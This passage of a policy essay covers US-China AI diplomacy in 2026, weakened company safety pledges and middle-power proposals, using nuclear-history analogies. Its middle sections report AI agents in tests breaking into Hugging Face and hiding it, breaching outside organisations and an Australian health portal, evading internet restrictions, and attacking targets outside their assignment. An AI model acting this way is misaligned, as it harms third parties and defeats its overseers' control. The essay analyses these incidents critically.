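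Within days Trump again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Bessent was more encouraging in November. He expected the coming meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, and expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin unless a human was involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to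 keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in Lima in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included it in its written account of the meeting. The new agreement covers many more decisions, but other governments have only an American minister's description of it on television. It is unclear what would count as a "major" operation, or whether an officer could satisfy the agreement by approving whatever the machine recommended. It is also unclear whether officials at Shenzhen exchanged any testing methods or whether the incident channel is working.

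Trump did change his language. He told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to set up "some joint guardrails", as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. He gave no details. He had said at Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but the two remarks can be reconciled. Trump seems to object to other countries supervising American AI, and may be willing to agree on some limits with the only rival he takes seriously. If so, he is moving towards claiming that he and Xi can manage the danger for everyone.

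### The pledge to pause

Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

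The old pledge mattered most in a close race, when a company has the strongest reason to skip precautions. The new condition removes the pledge in that case. Anthropic could reasonably argue that if it stopped alone, a less careful company would take its place, but it presumably knew it had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023.

The change resembles the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in some ways. Anthropic had made the promise itself, and it announced the change openly and broke no law. It also replaced the pledge with new duties to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports, so outsiders will be able to see more easily what the company is doing but will have less to hold it to.

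Other companies had also made their promises conditional or dropped them:

- In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.
- Google removed a pledge not to develop AI for weapons from its principles in February 2025. Two of its executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development".

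These companies had accepted a stricter standard together. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), announced at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The commitments made no exception for a company that was behind. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can raise them and say that it has kept its word. The five nuclear-weapon states have interpreted Article VI with similar freedom.

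### Refusing to slow down

Racing is harder to call a breach, because neither government promised to go slowly. Both have said openly that they want to win or at least catch up. In June 2026 Bessent said China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Three months later Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*).

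China has not offered to slow down either. Xi told Trump that competition "should be a race of catching up with one another", which is friendlier than Trump's language but still describes a race. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army is trying to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Liao warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, which would make Xi's promise of human control hard to keep.

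The American refusal is unusual because some of the companies had asked for a slowdown. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that the industry coordinate on the speed of progress and that governments cooperate globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta preferred to leave safeguards to the market, and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, saw no need for new regulation.

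The companies that wanted AI development to slow down kept working on it. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay. This was not hypocrisy, because he had asked for coordination and had not promised to stop alone. But a company in that position depends on its government to make everyone slow down together, and Trump had declined to do that.

### Intrusions during testing

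AI companies test their systems as agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The companies are supposed to isolate risky tests from the outside world, but in 2026 they failed to do so several times.

The largest known failure was at OpenAI. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in August that about 1,200 had been in contact with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They also tried to hide what they had done. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

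Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). It disclosed a fourth incident in September. OpenAI found that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer, and Australia also reported a breach.

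The companies chose to run dangerous tests with inadequate barriers, though none of them ordered an intrusion. Other states may hold that carelessness against them, as they seem to have done with Pakistan over A.Q. Khan. Repeated accidents are harder to forgive than a single one, and by September two of the leading companies had each had several.

All these incidents involved American companies, but that may be partly because the companies or their victims reported them. We can infer little from these incidents about how often Chinese companies' agents have done the same.

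### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. In the 2025 version of the framework, a model reached that level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. No earlier OpenAI model had reached it. The company began releasing Astra two days later.

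OpenAI released the model to a small number of organisations before opening it to paying users. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers may use its full hacking abilities. The company had also paused some internal work on Astra in August until it could strengthen its controls.

Britain's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters for cyber requests switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. The public does not get the version tested, so these figures do not measure how the released model behaves, but they show how much depends on the filters and on OpenAI's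 control of the version without them. The company had lost control of its agents at Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

Whether the release broke a commitment depends on how one reads OpenAI's rules. In the first version of the framework, in 2023, the company said it would release only models whose risk after safeguards was medium or lower. OpenAI can say that its safeguards reduced the public version's risk to an acceptable level. But OpenAI wrote the rules, rated the model and judged the safeguards itself. The IAEA would not accept a non-nuclear-weapon state inspecting its own reactors in this way.

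### Disclosures, pauses and a model held back

The companies have also behaved better than the nuclear powers usually did after an accident. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and let METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, publish their own findings the same day. OpenAI could not have kept the attack itself secret, though, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's July disclosure covered events that had begun months earlier.

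Both companies stopped some of their work, at a cost to themselves:

- OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until the 28th.
- Anthropic halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.
- In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools, apart from some exceptions. It promised to resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards.
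- OpenAI then gave up plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

Meta also said it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. These decisions are evidence against the charge that the companies will release anything to stay ahead. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example, because its developer found the fault itself, in a product it had planned to sell. But most of the pauses were short and followed an incident, and the companies alone decided when to start and end them. Anthropic's pause came after it had weakened its promise to pause, so a company can behave better than its policy requires.

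Letting outside evaluators in would do more to earn trust than another pause. In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Both promises are weaker than IAEA safeguards because the companies can withdraw them. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the inspections that Washington and Moscow allowed each other under the INF Treaty and New START, which were binding while those treaties were in operation. But those inspectors worked for the rival power, and no independent body inspects the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states.

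### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Each company is to have internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the risks. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The headline of the Associated Press (2026) report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reflects the central objection, which is that the companies will police themselves.

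OpenAI, one of the signatories, had already explained why a voluntary accord might not be enough when it called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, less than three weeks earlier. Some members of Congress want to go much further. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, said the priority must be "to rein in frontier AI labs", pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA.

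The accord still has some value as a standard. Six companies have now said an outside auditor should check their safety controls, so a company that dismisses its auditor will find that harder to explain. Trump also said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". But under the accord, companies would answer to auditors they hire and to an American president. People in other countries, including those whose systems the agents entered, have no role in it.

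### When a company's act counts against its government

The United States owns its nuclear warheads but not OpenAI, so a mistake by the company harms America's standing only if other states have a reason to blame the government for it. International law offers some guidance on when a state is to blame. The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers, says in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) that a state is normally responsible for what private people do only if it directed or controlled them, or later adopted their conduct as its own.

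A state can also be at fault for harm it failed to prevent. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but it must have known they were there and had not warned the ships. The Court said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

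Governments judging recognition do not have to follow these rules, and they are likely to consider three things.

**Failure to regulate** is the best reason to blame Washington for the intrusions. The government probably could not have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face. But Trump had revoked a Biden order that required developers to share safety test results with the government, and in December 2025 he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. After July he also knew what could go wrong. The Federal Trade Commission has been investigating the leading companies, and Trump says prosecutors can step in when necessary, but investigations and prosecutions mostly come after the harm. The longer the government leaves prevention to the companies, the more each new incident will look like a result of that choice.

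Trump has endorsed the racing and made it his government's policy. He has praised the American lead, promised not to "stifle" it and refused to slow it down. He has not endorsed the intrusions, so it would be wrong to say that the United States approved of the Hugging Face attack.

**Benefit** is a weaker ground. America gains wealth and power from its AI companies, but so do investors abroad and every country whose people use the models, and gaining from an act is different from choosing it. Benefit matters more when a government takes credit. A president who tells the United Nations that "we" are leading in AI cannot easily call the companies a private matter when their agents break into someone's computers.

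These tests should make it easier to blame Beijing for a Chinese company's release. Since 2023, China has required companies to register public generative AI services with the authorities, so the state has usually had a chance to object. Xi has also promoted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as an alternative to American ones. If someone misuses such a model, Xi's government will have both allowed and endorsed its release.

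The same reasoning limits the credit a government can take. OpenAI announced its September pause on or before the 25th, and Trump said the next day that there would be no brakes. The pause was OpenAI's decision, so it did little for the standing of the United States.

### Whether a worse rival excuses racing

American officials defend racing as the responsible choice. In November Bessent said keeping the technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. On this view, if America slowed down, China would lead and everyone would be less safe.

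This argument deserves to be taken seriously, because an American pause would not recall the Chinese open-weight models already in circulation, and defenders need capable AI too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) that agents based on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were on average twelve times as likely as those based on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to mislead them. The centre had an interest in the result and those models are now old, but the finding supports the idea that it matters who leads.

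The size of America's lead is a problem for this defence. Trump says that America is ahead "by a lot". In the same interview in which he defended racing, Bessent said that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips. If they are right, America can use some of its lead to work on safety. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, believes that the lead is real but that China is close enough to think it can catch up. If he is right, slowing down is riskier, but racing has not given America the safety margin that was supposed to justify it.

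A lead also protects people only if the leader keeps control of what it builds. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its model, Claude, against about thirty organisations. They could do this without China winning the AI race. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company, which weakens the claim that the main danger comes from the rival.

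The rival is sometimes another American company. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other for customers and investors, and when Anthropic made its pledge to pause depend on its lead over competitors, its nearest rivals were American. The US government could slow all of them equally without changing their ranking. It would still have to worry about China, but it could not use China to excuse a race between OpenAI and Anthropic.

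China can use the same defence. By that reasoning, a Chinese official who believes America would misuse its power should race too, and both countries will then take more risks than either wanted. The nuclear powers ended up in the same position when they modernised their arsenals.

The defence would be more convincing from a government that had tried to get its rival to slow down too and been refused. Xi has said publicly that he wants to keep AI under human control and cooperate on safety. He may not mean it, but proposing specific, verifiable limits would help to find out. Trump's "joint guardrails" have no content yet but could become such a proposal, and he and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

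## How other states have answered the AI leaders, and how far the nuclear comparison holds

The United States and China have kept their talks on AI between themselves. After the September summit, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, pointed out that no one else, not even Europe, took part in them. Yet people everywhere use the systems that American and Chinese companies build, and an agent that escapes from a test can break into a computer in any country.

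### The September call

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched a joint statement about frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They named no company or country, but The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) connected the statement with the attack on Hugging Face, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* mentioned similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta.

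The signatories made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

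The signatories did not say who would make the testing mandatory. A company cannot impose a legal duty on itself, so a government would have to do it, and most frontier developers are in the United States or China. The signatories also did not ask anyone to slow down.

Twenty-two leaders had signed by the launch, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Two were Finnish and one was Ursula von der Leyen, so they represented 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries the next day. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent at the launch, and no nuclear-armed state had signed.

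The group was unusually mixed for a statement about a dangerous technology. Eleven of the original 20 countries belong to NATO, while Ireland, Kazakhstan and South Africa are parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons. These governments all agreed to this text about AI even though they disagree on whether anyone should have nuclear weapons.

### A request for rules

The signatories did not object to American and Chinese companies building frontier models. They wanted to "realise AI's potential", and a company that tested its models, let evaluators in and reported its accidents would satisfy them. In this they resemble the conditional critics at NPT conferences. But those critics accuse custodians of breaking their side of a bargain, and the signatories accused nobody of that. They could have cited the Bletchley Declaration or the promises sixteen companies made in Seoul in 2024. Instead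 they asked for new rules, as though no bargain existed yet.

They did not recognise the AI leaders as custodians either, since they gave the United States and China no special duties or place in the proposed institution. That institution could also call governments together when a model became dangerous, whereas each company now sets its own thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses them.

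Some of the leaders were blunter in interviews. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that they and their aides thought the United States was reluctant to deal with the risks. Støre said he heard Trump saying that only beating China mattered. So at least some of them held American conduct against Washington, and the text may be neutral partly out of tact, since so many of them rely on America for their defence.

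Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the same meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports. China sounded more willing to accept outside rules, but a framework based on consensus would let it block any rule it disliked. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a more specific arrangement, a UN framework convention like the one on climate change.

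### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later President Macron hosted a meeting that produced a second statement. Only six countries signed it: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, although the United States did not sign. Google, Meta and China did not sign either.

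The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) declares that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of AI alone. By signing it, two of the leading American companies rejected the idea of a sole custodian, which their government had not done. They promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but accepted no common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was too weak.

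Campaigners want much more than either group of governments does. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. This is the closest parallel in AI to the ban treaty's rejection of every custodian, though a moratorium can end once its supporters think the technology is safe.

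### The breach in Australia

An OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it late, and a parliamentary hearing followed.

"Non-public" need not mean patients' medical records, so the phrase alone does not show how much harm the agent did. The delay is a serious fault either way, because a government that does not know about an intrusion cannot repair the weakness or warn the people affected. It also has trouble judging whether the company was careless if it has to rely on the company's own account.

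Australia had better grounds for blaming OpenAI than for blaming the United States. Under the reasoning in the Corfu Channel case, the United States would have been at fault for not warning Australia only if it knew of the danger. But the late notice strengthens the case for what Prime Minister Anthony Albanese requested when he signed the September call. If governments and companies had a duty to report such incidents promptly, Australia would not have had to depend on their goodwill.

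### What the UN's scientists add

On the day of the September call, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, which dealt with safety and the risk of losing human control (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). Aguirre (2026) says in *Statement* that the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face attack. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter rules, and the one word he quotes gives little indication of how sure the panel was.

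The panel could still help governments that do not build frontier models. It answers to neither AI leader, so it could spare those governments from taking one side's word, as governments without satellites had to do over the INF Treaty. It will need information from the companies, though, and Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from frontier laboratories to work with it.

In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, did not sign. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that he has argued the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of a threat to humanity. Containment standards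 are a sensible response to engineering failures, even if he is right.

### Conditions on market access

Aguirre wants every country to exclude AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. The European Union is best placed to try this, because it has a large market and already has a law, the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine those that fail to do so up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

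Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, also thinks governments should start with existing laws. He told reporters that governments were losing control over the companies, not the technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* says he wants the authorities to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. Fines are more practical than prison sentences, since most of these executives live outside Europe.

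Excluding a company would also hurt the country that did it. In the 1970s Canada could insist that Italy and South Korea ratify the NPT because it was selling them uranium and reactors. In AI the middle powers are mostly buyers, so if they refused to buy, their own hospitals and businesses would go without the best systems.

A country that supplies AI can also cut off the countries that buy it. In June 2026 the US government issued a directive blocking foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *No surprise, no wake-up call* (2026), from the European AI Forum, which wants Europe to build more of its own AI, called the directive a reminder of how much Europe relies on American providers. Washington could defend such an order as good stewardship because it keeps powerful models away from people who might misuse them, but it would look more like an abuse of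 power to a European company that had done nothing wrong.

Chinese models give governments an alternative to depending on America, so a government that quarrels with one supplier can turn to another. The Brussels Times reports that American models' share of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models, fell from around 70 per cent to nearer 30 per cent in a year. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, though, and American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market.

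This makes it easier to punish an American company and harder to insist on safety. Once a country has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, it can keep using it even if Beijing objects, and no regulator can withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

### Shared testing and incident reports

Britain did not join the September call when it launched, and has offered to act as an honest broker. Its AI Security Institute makes it well qualified, because few other governments have the staff to test frontier models before release. But until 11 October, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving the institute early access. Britain will find it hard to be an independent broker if the United States can decide what British experts see.

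American companies may also write the standards that foreign evaluators use. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, the six that signed the voluntary White House accord are to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Other governments can adopt the results, but the accord gives those governments no part in writing them.

Incident reporting requires less trust than testing, because a company can report a break-in without showing anyone its model. It also has a good nuclear precedent. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, which the Soviet Union was slow to admit, governments agreed in five months on a convention requiring each member state to give other countries early warning of a nuclear accident if a radioactive release might cross its borders. The September signatories asked for shared reporting of AI incidents but set no deadline and did not define a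 serious incident, so a company could still have told Australia late and claimed to have complied.

### Building their own

According to a memo from Uppsala University (2026), middle powers can either adopt foreign AI systems and risk restrictions, data theft or losing access to the best models, or limit their use of AI and fall behind economically and militarily. The memo recommends that they pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models.

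*Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that this is feasible. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates how much of this talent the middle powers have, because it includes people who grew up in Europe and now work in California. The paper suggests calling such people home, and concedes that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment.

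A joint programme would make its members harder to bully, but it would also add another competitor to the race. The members would be asking the AI leaders to accept restraint while trying to catch up with them, and would face the same temptation to release models early. The proposal is more convincing as protection against dependence than as a safety measure.

Some middle powers have leverage over the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands, which signed both calls, has so far restricted ASML's sales to China, largely at American urging. Using the same leverage against American companies would be much riskier, because the machines contain American parts and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence.

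### Where the nuclear comparison fails

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the peace researcher Sophia Hatz examined 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Researchers who make the comparison generally acknowledge large differences between the two technologies. AI is software, it changes quickly, and private companies have led its development from an early stage. No event comparable to Hiroshima has persuaded governments that they face the same danger. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, because it also helps to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

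The most important difference for a stewardship claim is that no treaty recognises an AI custodian, so the United States and China have no treaty status as custodians to lose. The NPT gives a special legal status to the five states that tested a weapon before 1967, whereas the Bletchley Declaration gives AI developers a responsibility but no privilege. Other governments can withhold recognition without a vote or a speech. The intrusions may have made them less willing to grant it, but it is hard to show that anyone withdrew it.

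India's experience with nuclear weapons shows that states can recognise a custodian without a treaty. Some American allies may already accept that the United States should lead in AI, but buying American models is poor evidence of this, because a government may buy them only because it has no better option.

AI also has no counterpart to Article VI, the binding duty to negotiate disarmament that critics of the nuclear powers can quote. Critics of the AI leaders have only declarations and voluntary promises, and a company can rewrite its own promises, as Anthropic has done. The nuclear powers can neglect Article VI partly because other states keep their promise not to build bombs. No country has promised to do without frontier AI, so the AI leaders cannot rely on similar restraint from the middle powers.

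Companies build AI, so it may be easier to hold its makers to account than nuclear-armed states. The Marshall Islands could not sue the United States at the International Court of Justice without American consent. A European regulator does not need the US government's permission to fine an American company that does business in Europe, though the United States may retaliate. The regulator would find it harder to penalize a Chinese developer that has no office in Europe and lets anyone download its model.

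Critics of AI leaders also want the technology. In the September call, they asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Non-nuclear-weapon states demanded something similar in the 1960s and won a right to peaceful nuclear energy. That right could work because inspectors can usually tell a power station from a bomb. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its computers or help a criminal break into them, so a custodian will find it harder to share the benefits without also sharing the danger.

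Verification would be harder too. Several of the studies Hatz reviewed propose monitoring advanced chips as the IAEA monitors uranium. It helps that chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, but they are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Unlike a warhead, a trained model can also be copied, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it without repeating the training.

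### The nuclear lessons that survive

AI today resembles nuclear technology in the 1940s more than in the later NPT era. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled uranium and all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study that Hatz covers, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that rivals will not think an AI proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead.

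When Dario Amodei proposed slowing frontier AI development, he also asked for tighter export controls to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". The Brussels Times reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed his proposal as fearmongering and that a Chinese state newspaper called it a Cold War playbook. Amodei may have good reasons for wanting democracies to stay ahead, but China is unlikely to agree to a slowdown designed to keep it behind.

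The NPT also preserved the nuclear powers' advantage, yet most of the world joined it. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this was because the superpowers could by then destroy each other and had a common interest in stopping the weapons from spreading. Many smaller states shared that interest and also received promises. An unequal agreement on AI might therefore succeed if Washington and Beijing both came to fear an uncontrolled race and other countries got something worth having in return.

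Among the proposals Hatz reviewed, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have its members regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits widely and deny chips to countries that stay outside. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", which would let advanced AI spread only to a limited extent and combine norms on its use with benefit-sharing. Both could still leave a group of advanced states in charge of everyone else, a danger Hatz points out. Outsiders would have more reason to accept this if they could enforce their right to a share of the benefits, instead of waiting for it as the non-nuclear-weapon states have waited for disarmament.

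Ding found that nuclear powers could share complex safety technology only with close technical cooperation and a good deal of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. The United States and China may therefore be able to warn each other about AI accidents well before they are willing to exchange their best testing methods.

The order of bargaining also matters. In 1995 the non-nuclear-weapon states extended the NPT indefinitely before they knew whether the nuclear powers would meet their disarmament targets. The September signatories have given the AI leaders nothing comparable, so they can still insist on deadlines and independent inspection before accepting a special role for anyone. Their position will weaken if their economies come to depend on foreign models before they agree on what to ask for.
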